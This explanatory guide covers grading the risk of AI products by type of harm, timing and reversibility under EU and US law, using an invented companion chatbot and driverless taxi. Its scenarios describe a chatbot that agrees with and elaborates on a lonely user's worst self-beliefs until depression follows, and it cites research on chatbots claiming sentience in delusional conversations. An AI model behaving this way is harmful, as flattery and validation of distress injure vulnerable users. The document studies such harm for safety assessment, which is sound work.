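# Classifying the risk of AI products by type of harm, timing and reversibility

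## What is classified, and how to describe a harm before rating it

Risk classification is a routine part of product safety. Before selling a ladder or a drain cleaner, a company works out how it could hurt someone, how badly and how often, and grades the risk. Regulators do the same when a product already on sale is found to have a fault, and they use the grade to help decide whether a warning label is enough or the product must be taken off the market. Companies and regulators now apply this practice to AI products, such as chatbots and driving software, but it suits them imperfectly. A chatbot has no physical hazards such as sharp edges, its maker can change it overnight, and a person it harms may not notice for months.

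Each possible harm from an AI product is classified by its type (such as a broken leg, depression, lost money or a violated right), how soon it appears, and whether anyone can undo it. The company uses this classification, together with an estimate of how likely the harm is, to decide what to do. It may be able to patch the fault while people keep using the product. It may have to restrict the product by removing a feature or excluding a place of use or a group of users. Or it may have to take the product offline, either permanently or until it meets stated conditions (a suspension).

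Before people can rate a harm or argue about it, they need a short account of what the product does, how that affects a particular kind of person, and what injury or illness follows. A claim like "the chatbot is unsafe for teenagers" is too vague to rate.

### Hazard, harm and risk

A hazard is a property or behaviour of a product that could cause harm. Harm is the injury, illness, loss or violation of rights that a person then suffers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/417* (2019), which contains risk-assessment guidelines for national authorities, explains the difference with a ladder. The hazard is that anyone who climbs a ladder might fall off it, and no design can remove that hazard. Most people still come down unhurt, and harm is less likely if the climber is careful.

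Severity is how bad the harm is for the person who suffers it (EU authorities grade it on four levels). Probability is the chance of the harm happening during the product's foreseeable lifetime. *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), the European Union's general law on consumer product safety, defines risk as the combination of the two, and the resulting rating is the risk level. The highest level, *serious risk*, calls for rapid intervention by the authorities. Its definition explicitly includes risks whose effects are not immediate, so a chatbot whose users fall ill a year later can pose a serious risk.

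Risk combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood, and it is easy to leave one out. The European Commission's 2019 guidelines give the example of a hammer with a weak head and a weak grip. If the head shatters, a piece can blind someone, which a broken grip cannot do. An assessor who ranks the two faults only by the worst injury each could cause has assessed the hazard but ignored how rarely splinters reach an eye. Ranking them only by likelihood would ignore how severe the eye injury could be.

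A product can also carry a risk without being hazardous itself. The guidelines' example is the reflective jacket that a driver puts on after an accident to warn oncoming traffic. If the strips reflect too little light, the jacket itself injures nobody, but the driver standing on the road is in danger. Some AI safety features have the same problem. If a filter meant to detect suicidal messages misses one, it doesn't harm the user directly, but the user is less protected than they have reason to believe.

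### Who classifies, and when

The provider, meaning the company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, is the first to assess its risks. EU product-safety law calls this company the manufacturer. It must carry out an internal risk analysis before it puts a product on the market, record the result in technical documentation, and keep that documentation current and available for ten years. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) add that the documentation should cover every risk the company has identified, whatever its level. Under the guidelines, a company that buys mugs from another firm and prints its own logo on them becomes their manufacturer. By the same logic, a firm that puts its name on a chatbot is the chatbot's manufacturer even if another company owns the underlying language model.

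The deployer, which uses the system in its own work, should classify the risk again before it starts using the system, because it knows things the provider could only guess at. Suppose a provider's analysis of a chatbot assumed that users would be healthy adults, and a care home then offers the chatbot to residents, some of whom have dementia. The care home still needs its own scenarios, even though the software is identical.

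After a fault appears, the company's incident team or a national authority classifies the risk. They usually have less time but better evidence, because something has happened. Under the European Commission's 2019 guidelines, a single scenario may be enough when it follows a specific complaint. For anyone classifying risk before a fault appears, the guidelines also warn that a short or empty accident record is no reason to presume the risk is low, and that even statistics about the same product can mislead if its design has since changed. If a provider updates its model every few weeks, incident figures from several months ago may describe a version no longer in use.

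### What counts as the product

A risk classification can apply to a trained model, which may be used in dozens of apps, or to a single feature, such as a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations. It can also apply to an entire hosted service, which runs on the company's servers and which users reach over the internet. For cars, it can apply to a single vehicle or to the fleet.

EU guidelines give some help with the choice. The European Commission's 2019 guidelines let the assessor examine a distinct part alone if it contains the hazard and consumers can also get it separately, such as a notebook computer's rechargeable battery that may overheat. The Commission's 2025 guidelines require documentation for each product model, not each unit, but treat units as separate products if they differ in ways that may affect safety. Two versions of a chatbot with different safety filters would therefore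 seem to need separate documentation.

A workable rule for AI is to classify the smallest unit that carries the hazard and that someone can correct or switch off on its own. If only the voice mode causes trouble, the voice mode is the product to classify. If the fault is in driving software that every car runs, the product is the whole fleet, whereas a cracked sensor concerns only the car that has it. A fault in a model shared by several apps needs to be described for both the model and the app, because the model's developer can correct it once for everybody, but how it hurts people depends on the app.

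### Is software a product in law?

Product-safety law and liability law both use the word "product". Product-safety law governs what companies may sell and what authorities may order them to do. Liability law decides who pays after someone is harmed.

The EU's product safety regulation defines a product as "any item" supplied to consumers or likely to reach them, and does not mention stand-alone software. The Commission's 2025 guidelines nevertheless count apps and software as products, "including for example chatbots". They also treat mental health as part of safety, so a product's design should not cause depression, anxiety or poor sleep. Lawyers have questioned the inclusion of stand-alone software. Cooley's *European Commission* (2024) called it controversial because the law does not state it, and Taylor Wessing (2025) found it questionable given how the legislation came about. The guidelines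 state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the interpretation. Still, a chatbot provider would be unwise to rely on winning that argument, because the Commission names chatbots as an example.

The regulation covers products that consumers use in the course of a service, such as a rented bicycle or a gym treadmill, but not services themselves. It also excludes transport equipment that consumers ride in and that a service provider operates directly. As worded, this exclusion covers a driverless taxi run by a taxi company, which is left to vehicle and transport law.

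EU liability law is more explicit. The 2024 Product Liability Directive defines software as a product, and its recitals extend this to software accessed through the cloud. The directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

In the United States, whether an AI app counts as a product depends on the court, and sometimes on how the plaintiff has drafted the claim. The classification matters because strict product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defect without proof that it was careless. The leading chatbot case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which a Florida mother brought after her 14-year-old son's suicide. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* recounts that the company argued software is not a tangible good and so falls outside strict liability, but in May 2025 the court refused to dismiss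 the case. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes the judge's ruling that the app is a product for claims that arise from defects in the app, but not for claims that arise from ideas or expressions in it. The court also let claims against Google proceed, on the theory that Google had taken a substantial part in integrating its models into the app, so a supplier of models can face such a suit too.

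That ruling decided only that the case could continue. The parties settled before any judgment on the merits, and Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026) regards the product question as still open. Moen's *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026), a survey of court records for the app maker veisund, found no court that had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by late October 2026. More rulings are likely, as twelve cases against OpenAI over ChatGPT are now proceeding together in San Francisco, according to the National Law Review. In a separate suit, Google argues that a chatbot's output varies too much between conversations for product liability to apply at all, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026).

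Social media cases show how far judges can diverge on similar facts. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, which argues for extending product liability to platforms, collects the Californian ones:

- In *K.G.M. v. Meta* the court held that platforms are services, partly because nobody can reach out and touch them. The jury never heard the product claims, though in March 2026 it found Meta and YouTube negligent.
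- In the parallel federal litigation the court declined to call whole platforms products, but accepted that particular design features could be.
- In *Neville v. Snap* the court called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the case go on.
- Over the Uber app, two California courts saw a transport service and a federal court saw a product.

The federal approach is the useful one for writing a classification because it requires a precise description. In *Bogard v. TikTok* (summarised by Dechert), the court dismissed the claims in February 2025, partly because the parents who brought them had not clearly identified the product or the defect. A risk file that attributes a harm to "the platform" also fails to identify either clearly.

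### Withdrawal and recall

For physical goods, withdrawal and recall are separate acts. Under the European Union's regulation, withdrawal stops a product in the supply chain from reaching buyers, and recall aims to get back what consumers already have. A toy maker can withdraw a toy while ten thousand of them remain in people's homes.

A hosted service leaves no copy with the user, so when the company switches off its servers, new customers cannot start using it and existing customers cannot continue. Where people have their own copies, stopping distribution does not end existing use. A company can stop offering a model for download, but it has no means of getting back the copies that people have already made.

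The word "recall" is an awkward fit for software fixes. *What Is (and Isn't) a Product Recall?*, by Astvansh, Antia and Tellis, describes how Tesla corrected its Autopilot software over the air in 2021 without telling the US road-safety regulator or the affected owners. The regulator replied that the law requires a manufacturer to notify it and start a recall. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has long called the word "anachronistic and just flat wrong" for a software fix. After reviewing several hundred documents and interviewing 25 practitioners, the three researchers defined a recall as anything an organisation does, voluntarily or under legal order, to keep people from using goods that are defective or do not comply with the rules. This definition does not require goods to be returned, so it includes switching off a faulty chatbot. Readers who see that a US company has "recalled" its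 cars would need to check whether any went back to a workshop, since the fix may have been a software update.

### Writing the scenario

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024) sets the method that national authorities in the EU must follow. It does not bind companies, but a company that writes its own analysis in the same form can roughly predict what an authority would conclude.

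The method's central tool is the harm scenario, the sequence of steps by which a hazard leads to a harm. The assessor begins with an intended user who uses the product in a foreseeable way, and writes a separate scenario for each hazard. Every scenario contains at least these steps:

1. At some point in the life one can expect of it, the product proves faulty or creates a danger.
2. That fault or danger causes an accident, or affects somebody's health or safety for the worse.
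3. The person suffers harm as a result.

An assessor may divide the steps further, up to five in all. The 2019 guidelines mentioned only an accident in the middle step. The newer, wider wording helps with chatbots, since a person can become depressed over several months without any accident.

The limit of five has to do with arithmetic. The assessor later gives each step a probability and multiplies them, so an extra step can lower the total and can never raise it. The European Commission's 2019 guidelines work this through for the hammer. The head breaks at some point in the hammer's life (1 in 10), a piece flies at the user (1 in 10), it hits the head and not the rest of the upper body (1 in 3), and it hits an eye (1 in 20):

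1/10 × 1/10 × 1/3 × 1/20 = 1/6,000

If an assessor adds the step "the user is standing in front of the wall" and gives it a probability of 1 in 2, the overall probability drops to 1 in 12,000. The hammer is still as dangerous as before, because the other steps already implied the user's position. Adding redundant steps like this makes any product look safer, so the 2024 rules require clear, concise steps along the shortest path to harm.

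Combining everything into one step is no better. The 2019 guidelines call the resulting number a "guesstimate" that invites criticism of the whole assessment. With separate steps, people who disagree can at least identify which step they disagree on.

Several injuries from one chain of events belong in one scenario. If a motorcycle's brakes fail and the rider injures their head, hands and legs, the assessor judges those injuries together. If the same motorcycle also has a leaking battery, the leak is a separate hazard and gets its own scenario.

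If the first scenario already produces the highest risk level, the assessor can normally stop. Otherwise, the next step is to vary the person and the use. Children and older people are the obvious vulnerable groups, but the 2019 guidelines note that anyone can become vulnerable in some situations, such as when the instructions are in a language they can't read. Someone who has just lost a partner and is talking to a chatbot at three in the morning is a comparable modern case. The ordinary user's scenario is still needed, because cases involving vulnerable users may be so rare that the ordinary user's scenario yields the higher risk. Bystanders also count, since a person standing next to a chainsaw operator may not be wearing goggles even if the operator is.

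An assessment should include foreseeable misuse even where the instructions forbid it, since warnings do not always work. Under the European Union's regulation, an assessor must consider whether children are likely to use a product that was not designed for them, so the assessor may still have to consider a 15-year-old user when the terms of service say "18 and over". It is hard to draw the line between foreseeable and far-fetched misuse, but the 2019 guidelines allow an assessor to include a far-fetched scenario because its very low probability will keep it from dominating the result.

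How easily people can see the hazard also matters. Most AI faults are hard to detect, like a short circuit inside an iron, rather than obvious, like the sharp blades of scissors.

### Two invented products

The companion chatbot is a phone app that a company sells by subscription. It runs on the company's servers and uses a language model that another firm supplies. It stores conversations and draws on them in later ones. Its hazard is that in long conversations it tends to confirm and elaborate on whatever the user has written, including the user's worst thoughts about themselves. The intended user is an adult who feels lonely and wants somebody to talk to, and the foreseeable use is an hour of conversation most evenings.

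1. During a bad month, the user writes repeatedly that friends only put up with them, and the chatbot's replies agree and supply reasons.
2. The user's distress worsens; they stop answering friends and sleep badly.
3. The user develops a depression and can no longer work.

Further scenarios would cover a teenager who gets past the age check, a user already diagnosed with depression, and a user who uses the app in place of a therapist. If the app also has a filter for suicidal messages that misses some, that is a separate hazard with its own scenario.

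The driverless taxi belongs to a company that runs a fleet of identical cars in one city. Passengers order a car by phone and sit in the back. The taxi's hazard is that its driving software sometimes fails to recognise a temporary road closure, especially where cones stand far apart and the map still shows an open road. The intended user is a passenger, who does nothing unusual in this scenario.

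1. On an ordinary night-time trip, the car reaches a closure for roadworks, and its software classes a gap between two cones as an open lane.
2. The car drives into the work zone at normal road speed.
3. It fails to stop in time and hits a road worker.
4. The worker suffers a broken thigh bone.

The injured person here is a bystander who never chose to use the product and had good reason to think the road was shut. In a second scenario, the injured person would be a passenger whose taxi drops into an open trench. Foreseeable misuse of a taxi differs from that of a chatbot because the passenger has so little to do. A passenger might unfasten the seat belt early, or climb out among the machinery once the car has stopped.

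## Deciding whether the harm is physical or psychological

The main scenarios for the two invented products end in a depression and a broken thigh bone. Safety and liability laws generally count the broken bone as harm. Whether they count the depression depends on the law, and often on how ill the user has become, so a company needs to write more than "psychological harm" in its risk file. It also has to deal with harms that are partly mental and partly bodily, such as a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot.

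### How the rules draw the line

Under the European Union's general product safety regulation, an assessment of a digitally connected product should cover its health risk, "including the risk to mental health, especially of vulnerable consumers". Those words are in a recital, one of the opening paragraphs that explain a law's purpose but create no duties by themselves. Article 6, which lists what an assessor must consider, does not repeat them. Another recital quotes the World Health Organization's definition of health as "complete physical, mental and social well-being". Almost nobody meets that standard, so it can't serve as a threshold, but the definition makes it hard for a company to argue that "health" in the regulation means only physical health. The Commission's 2025 guidelines count even poor sleep as a health risk, though it often involves no illness.

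EU liability law is narrower. The new product liability law is *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). In the text that the Council of the European Union published, Article 6 grants compensation for "death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health". A recital adds that the damage is medically certified as well as recognised, affects the person's general state of health, and could require therapy or treatment. It also refers to the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases.

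The difference could matter to somebody who never saw a doctor while using the product. That person may have no claim if certification at the time is essential, but if recognition is enough, an expert who examines them during the lawsuit might provide it. No court has had to decide which is required, because the directive does not cover products already on the market. Those products remain under a 1985 directive, which refers to "personal injuries" without mentioning psychological health.

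Distress, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not qualify on their own under the new directive. If a chatbot humiliates a user over their ethnicity, the user has no claim under the directive unless a recognised illness follows, though other laws may help. Compensation for a recognised illness can also cover pain and suffering where national law allows.

A chatbot harms people mainly through words, which gives its provider another possible defence. The directive does not count information as a product or cover the content of digital files such as e-books, so a provider could argue that a cruel reply is content and falls outside it. The opposing argument, that the fault lies in the software that composes such replies, looks stronger because the directive's recitals make a manufacturer liable for harm from a product it designed to be able to develop unexpected behaviour.

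The EU's AI Act bans nine practices, including harmful manipulation and the harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities, according to the European Commission's overview, *AI Act*. These two bans took effect in February 2025. Article 5 bans manipulation only if it distorts a person's behaviour, leads to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause "significant harm". Under the Act's recitals, this includes effects on physical health, psychological health and finances. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the banned practices also include psychological harm. Whether it is significant is decided case by case, based on factors such as how vulnerable the people are and how long the harm lasts. RTR, Austria's broadcasting and telecoms regulator, similarly reads damage under the Act as physical, psychological, social or economic.

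The ban on manipulation can apply without a diagnosis, but only if the product changes the user's behaviour. It does not cover a chatbot that makes a user miserable without affecting any decision. It could cover one that makes users feel guilty for logging off, so that they stay up half the night, if significant harm is likely. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities covers those that come from age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. That clearly includes a teenager's vulnerability, but it is less clear whether it includes that of an adult who is merely lonely.

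Toys have the lowest threshold for psychological harm. The EU adopted a new toy safety regulation in 2025, and its rules apply from 2030. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for Regulation on the safety of toys* (2025), a negotiating paper from March 2025, sets out the Commission, Parliament and Council texts side by side. All three prohibit risks to health, "including the psychological and mental health, well-being and cognitive development of children". This wording doesn't require an illness, so it would cover a talking bear that held back a toddler's cognitive development even if the child were happy.

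The negotiators had not yet agreed on internet-connected toys. Parliament wanted manufacturers to consider mental-health risks "according to reasonable best efforts", while the stricter compromise draft required that such toys present no risk to mental health when children use them as intended. Companies that sell connected toys need to check which version the adopted regulation contains. The law covers a plush toy that runs on a language model, but not a companion app for adults that uses the same model.

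Some American rules count only bodily harm. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report a loss of control over a model if it causes "death or bodily injury". A loss of control that left a thousand users depressed would not qualify. The federal road-safety regulator's standing order on automated driving requires companies to report crashes, and a crash must involve a physical impact. The order therefore doesn't require a report if a driverless taxi terrifies a road worker but stops in time. Another 2025 California law, however, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts.

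### Mental harm as a "serious incident"

Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk AI systems will have to report serious incidents, including any that lead to "serious harm to a person's health". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets this to include mental as well as bodily harm. Its examples of serious harm include "serious psychological disease", meaning one that keeps someone from significant life activities such as everyday functioning.

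Other examples on the Commission's list can cover mental harm. One is a condition that requires a hospital stay. The draft does not limit this to bodily conditions, so admission to a psychiatric ward should count. The Commission took the list largely from guidance on medical devices, which helps explain why so much of it concerns surgery, body structures and birth defects.

The link between the AI system and the illness can be indirect. The draft's test is whether the harm, in the form it took, would have happened without the incident. For example, a patient might receive the wrong treatment because a doctor relied on an AI system's misreading of a medical image. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, concludes that an indirect link is enough to require a report. A chatbot that deepens a user's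 depression also causes harm indirectly. But none of the draft's examples of indirect causation involves mental illness, and depression usually has several causes, so it is hard to predict how the Commission would treat the case of a user who had months of bleak conversations with a chatbot and also lost a job.

The guidance is still a draft. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments until 7 November 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, which covers changes to the Act that the EU published in July 2026, reports that the final version had not yet appeared. It seems to have still been unpublished in early December. The July 2026 changes postponed most requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

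This reporting duty may not apply to companion chatbots, because they may not count as high-risk. The draft is still a useful standard for judging mental harm, since few official texts specify how ill a person must be before the harm an AI system has done them counts as serious.

### Distress, diagnosable illness and lasting loss of function

These rules leave a company with three places to draw the line.

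Distress is the lowest threshold, covering fear, sadness, shame or lost sleep, however brief. It includes nearly everyone a product harms mentally, but also many people the product has not harmed. A chatbot that refuses to write a student's essay causes distress, and so does one that correctly tells a user to see a doctor about a lump. The toy rules come closest to this threshold, because a child's "well-being" can suffer without any illness.

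The new liability directive sets the threshold for psychological harm at diagnosable illness. Under the current edition of the ICD, a depressive episode requires at least five of ten listed symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest, for most of the day, nearly every day, for at least two weeks. Someone who is miserable for ten days does not qualify. A user who depends on a chatbot for company and has dropped their friends does not qualify either, unless they also meet the criteria for a recognised disorder. The ICD has a diagnosis for disordered gaming but none specific to chatbots.

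Lasting loss of function means that for a long time a person cannot do what they used to do, such as work, study or look after their children. It depends on what the person can do, not on their diagnosis, so attendance records from a school or employer can help to show it. It excludes people who recover quickly, even after a terrible week in hospital, and people who are ill but force themselves to go to work every day.

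Real rules can combine these thresholds. The Commission's draft on serious incidents requires both a disease and an effect on daily life, but it sets no minimum duration. Severe anxiety that keeps a person indoors for three weeks could therefore qualify, though few people would call the loss lasting.

The choice of threshold also determines when a company first counts the harm. Suppose that in March the companion chatbot's user begins crying after most conversations. In April a doctor diagnoses depression, though the user still gets to work with great effort. In May they stop working, and in August they are still at home. The user crosses the distress threshold in March and the illness threshold in April. A company that counts only lasting loss of function would have to wait until the summer to identify it with confidence, and the chatbot could harm other people in the same way during those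 extra months.

### Harms that are partly mental and partly bodily

Death and bodily injury count as harm even under rules that exclude mental illness. If a user dies by suicide or injures themselves after conversations with a chatbot, nobody needs a psychiatric diagnosis to establish the harm, and the dispute is about whether the chatbot caused it. *Garcia*, the Florida case over a 14-year-old's suicide, raised that question, but the parties settled before a court decided it.

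The new EU directive makes cause somewhat easier to prove. Under the text from the Council of the European Union, a court must presume the causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically goes with the defect. It must also do so if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the link is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works internally. The company may try to rebut either presumption.

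The company could also argue that the user was partly at fault, since the directive allows a court to reduce liability on that ground. It is uncertain whether this argument would succeed for a chatbot provider in a case of suicide. It seems weak where the user was a child, because the directive's idea of foreseeable use includes the foreseeable behaviour of children. It also seems weak where the app's filter for suicidal messages failed. Courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, did so, and the same reasoning would plausibly extend to a filter.

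A case in which conversations with a chatbot lead to bodily injury belongs under both psychological and physical harm. The injury comes at the end of a process that may have lasted months, and the company can correct only what the chatbot wrote during that time.

Physical injury can also lead to mental illness. The road worker whose leg the taxi breaks may be unable to bear standing next to traffic even after the bone has healed. The ICD describes post-traumatic stress disorder as following an extremely threatening or horrific event. For at least several weeks, the person relives the event, avoids reminders of it and feels under constant threat. The liability directive treats both the fracture and the disorder as personal injury. It also allows national law to compensate indirect victims, who suffer damage because of what happened to somebody else. These might include the worker's spouse,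 if the accident made the spouse ill too.

The hardest case to classify is one in which the product frightens someone without touching them. Suppose the taxi drives into the work zone at speed and stops half a metre from the worker. If the worker's fear passes by evening, it counts as distress, which neither the liability directive nor the Commission's draft on serious incidents would cover. If the worker develops post-traumatic stress disorder, the directive appears to cover it, because Article 6 requires damage to psychological health but not a collision.

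American courts have been more reluctant to allow claims for emotional harm. In *Consolidated Rail v. Gottshall* (1994), a case about railway workers, the US Supreme Court limited claims for carelessly caused emotional harm to people who suffered a physical impact or were in immediate danger of one. A road worker half a metre from the bumper would pass that test, but a colleague watching from a safe distance would not. State courts' rules vary, and some are more generous to bystanders who see a close relative injured.

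### Recording the route and the result

Most of this confusion comes from using one label for two facts. A risk file can avoid it with separate entries.

1. The **route** is how the product affects the person. It is physical if force, heat, electricity or a substance acts on the body. It is psychological if the product works through what the person reads, hears, sees, believes or feels.
2. The **result** is the injury or illness that the person ends up with, which may be bodily, mental or both.
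3. The result determines which legal threshold applies and how severe the harm is. The route tells the company where to look for evidence and what to change.
4. If only some of the people who suffer one harm go on to suffer another, the further harm gets its own scenario.

Under this rule, if a chatbot tells a user the wrong dose of a medicine, the harm has a psychological route and a physical result. The route is psychological even if the user was never upset, because the user believed something false and acted on it. The company also has to correct the chatbot's words, as it would if they had caused depression.

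A short calculation shows why the further harm needs its own scenario. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 1 in 1,000 users develops a depression because of the chatbot, and that 1 in 50 of those users goes on to injure themselves:

1/1,000 × 1/50 = 1/50,000

An assessor needs separate scenarios for depression and self-injury, because depression is fifty times as common and self-injury is more serious. Injuries that happen together, like the motorcyclist's, can still share a scenario.

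Applied to the two invented products, the rule gives entries like these:

| What happens | Route | Result | Highest threshold reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot's user cries and sleeps badly for a week | Psychological | Distress | Distress |
| The user develops a depression and cannot work for six months | Psychological | Mental illness | Lasting loss of function |
| The depressed user injures themselves | Psychological | Bodily injury and mental illness | Counts as bodily injury, whatever the diagnosis |
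| The taxi breaks a road worker's thigh bone | Physical | Bodily injury | Counts as bodily injury |
| The same worker later develops post-traumatic stress disorder | Physical | Mental illness | Diagnosable illness, or more if they cannot return to work |
| The taxi stops just short of a worker, who is shaken until evening | Psychological | Distress | Distress |
| The taxi stops just short of a worker, who jumps aside and breaks a wrist | Psychological | Bodily injury | Counts as bodily injury |

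The car didn't hit anything, so its collision sensors may not have recorded the incident. If the taxi company searches its logs only for impacts, it will miss the broken wrist. It therefore needs to record near misses as well as crashes, even where no rule requires it to report them.

The chatbot company has the opposite problem. It may have a complete record of every conversation but know nothing about what happened to the user afterwards. Unless users, their families or their doctors have some way to tell it, the company may have to guess the outcome.

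### How strict the threshold should be

One argument for a medical threshold is that a diagnosis is easier to prove than unhappiness. A diagnosis has a date and published criteria, and another doctor can check it, whereas unhappiness has many causes and often only the unhappy person can describe it. A medical threshold is also more consistent. Assessors in different countries who all use the ICD have a reasonable chance of agreeing on whether a user is ill, but much less chance of agreeing on whether a user's distress was bad enough to count.

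A strict threshold also keeps out trivial claims. The Supreme Court gave this reason in *Gottshall*, along with the fear of fraud and unlimited liability. The European Commission uses a related argument in its draft to limit which rights violations companies must report. It argues that without a filter, authorities would keep receiving reports of incidents that require no action from them.

If any distress counted as harm, a chatbot that never contradicted its user would look safest on paper. The invented companion chatbot is dangerous because it agrees too readily, so a very low threshold could lead its maker to worsen the fault that the threshold is supposed to correct.

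The most practical objection to a medical threshold is delay. Depression must last at least two weeks to meet the diagnostic criteria, and the person then has to get an appointment. Depressed people often put off seeking help, and some users have no doctor. Meanwhile, the company may have clear signs of trouble on its own servers. The liability directive extends the usual ten-year limit on claims to 25 years for latent injuries. This helps people who sue late, but it doesn't warn later users.

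A second difficulty is that children can miss a stage of growing up without having an illness that a doctor could diagnose. A child who spends two years confiding mostly in a chatbot may have no disorder but have few friends and little practice at making them. The toy rules protect "cognitive development" separately from mental health, which suggests that the legislators recognized this problem.

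Adults can also suffer serious harm without a diagnosis. A chatbot might encourage someone to cut off their family or quit their job, and that person could regret it for years without ever being ill.

The arguments for a strict threshold are strongest when a court has to award money or an authority has to act on a report, and much weaker when a company is deciding what to monitor and change. Before a product goes on sale, nobody has been diagnosed with an illness from using it, so an assessor can only judge whether a doctor would be likely to diagnose one. Requiring a certified illness at that stage would leave the psychological part of the file empty.

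A sensible policy for the companion chatbot would be to treat distress as a warning sign and investigate when it becomes more common or lasts longer. A harm would go into the risk file once the likely result is a diagnosable illness, even if no one has been diagnosed yet. For users under 18, it would also go in if the likely result is lost schooling, lost friendships or slower development.

Adults who are dependent on the chatbot but not ill would still not be counted. The company could include the worst of these cases by also recording any lasting loss of function, even without a diagnosis. It would then face more disputes about cause, since people withdraw from work and friends for many reasons unrelated to an app.

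## Grading the severity of psychological harm

A company that includes a case of depression in its risk file also has to grade how severe it is. The European Commission's 2019 guidelines describe four levels of severity and sort common bodily injuries into them, with a broken thigh bone at level 3. They have no such list for mental illness, so the assessor has to base the grade on evidence about the person.

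### From a complaint to a grade

Suppose a woman tells the maker of a companion chatbot that her brother talks to it every night and has stopped going to work. An assessor would want to know what symptoms he has, how long they have lasted, what he can no longer do and what treatment he needs.

Clinicians measure symptoms with questionnaires. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) describes four common ones. On the PHQ-9, people rate how often they have had each of nine symptoms of depression in the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total of 0 to 27. Doctors usually read 10 or more as at least moderate depression and 20 or more as severe. The GAD-7 does the same for anxiety, and the WHO-5 measures well-being, so a high score is good. The ODSIS measures how severe a person's depression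 is and how much it interferes with their life, which makes it the closest of the four to a measure of lost function.

The last question on the PHQ-9, about thoughts of death and self-harm, is the most important, but a person can give it the highest score and still total less than 10. The assessor should read that answer separately from the total.

Questionnaires work less well for delusions, because someone who is certain that a chatbot has given them a mission will not report the belief as a symptom. A trained interviewer has to judge it. Dependence on a chatbot is even harder to grade. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers mostly measure it with questions adapted from questionnaires on smartphone or internet addiction, or with questions of their own, and that nobody has validated these against clinical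 assessments. A high score is a reason to ask the user more, but it isn't enough to determine the grade.

### Where the physical scale fits and where it fails

The Commission's four levels are based on treatment, time and lost function, all of which apply to mental illness to some extent. The right-hand column below gives suggested equivalents for psychological harm, which have no official standing.

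| Level | Bodily injury, in the 2019 guidelines | Suggested equivalent for psychological harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First aid is enough, and the injury barely affects functioning | Distress that passes within days or a few weeks while the user keeps up work, sleep and friendships |
| 2 | May need an emergency visit but generally no hospital stay; affects functioning for up to about six months | An illness that a doctor or therapist can treat without admission, with recovery within about six months |
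| 3 | Normally needs a hospital stay and affects functioning for more than six months or permanently | An illness that needs inpatient or crisis care, or that stops the user working, studying or caring for others for more than six months |
| 4 | Is or could be fatal, or causes more than about 10% disability | Suicide, an attempt that could have killed, or a severe and lasting disability |

Of the measures used to grade physical injury, duration applies best to psychological harm, because time off work can be counted the same way whatever the cause. It works less well for illnesses that come and go. A user who has three depressive episodes of three months each is ill for nine months in total but never reaches the six-month threshold in one stretch. Adding the episodes together gives a fairer grade.

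The hospital criterion works poorly for psychological harm, because whether a depressed person is admitted depends on free beds, local practice and whether anybody knows how ill they are. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but hid them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. A grade based on the treatment she received would have been far too low. The assessor should therefore base the grade on the treatment the person needed. Level 3 in the right-hand column also has "or" where the guidelines have "and", because a user can lose a year to depression without being admitted to hospital.

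Level 4, by contrast, is too broad if read literally. Any serious depression could be fatal, so nearly every case would go at the top of the scale. Suicide has its own scenario, so the assessor can grade the depression by its usual effects.

The companion chatbot user in the earlier timeline, who stopped work in May, is at level 2 on this scale in August. If they are still at home in December, the grade rises to 3. Before the product goes on sale, there is no actual user to grade, so the assessor has to decide which course is typical of the scenario. If the evidence doesn't settle this, it seems wise to record both grades and check later whether the difference changes the risk level.

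### Reading a chat log

A chatbot company usually has no questionnaire from the user, but an assessor can look for signs of harm in the conversations. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. They drew up 28 codes, such as "user expresses suicidal thoughts" and "chatbot claims to be sentient", and used a language model to apply them. Its labels matched the researchers' 78% of the time on a sample they also labelled by hand.

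The model's flags were not reliable enough for the gravest codes, so two of the researchers read every flagged message. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged as suicidal, but only 82 of the 133 flagged as violent towards others. The model probably also missed some messages, because the team had set a strict cut-off to limit false alarms. A company that grades harm from automatic flags alone will overstate its severity for some users and understate it for others.

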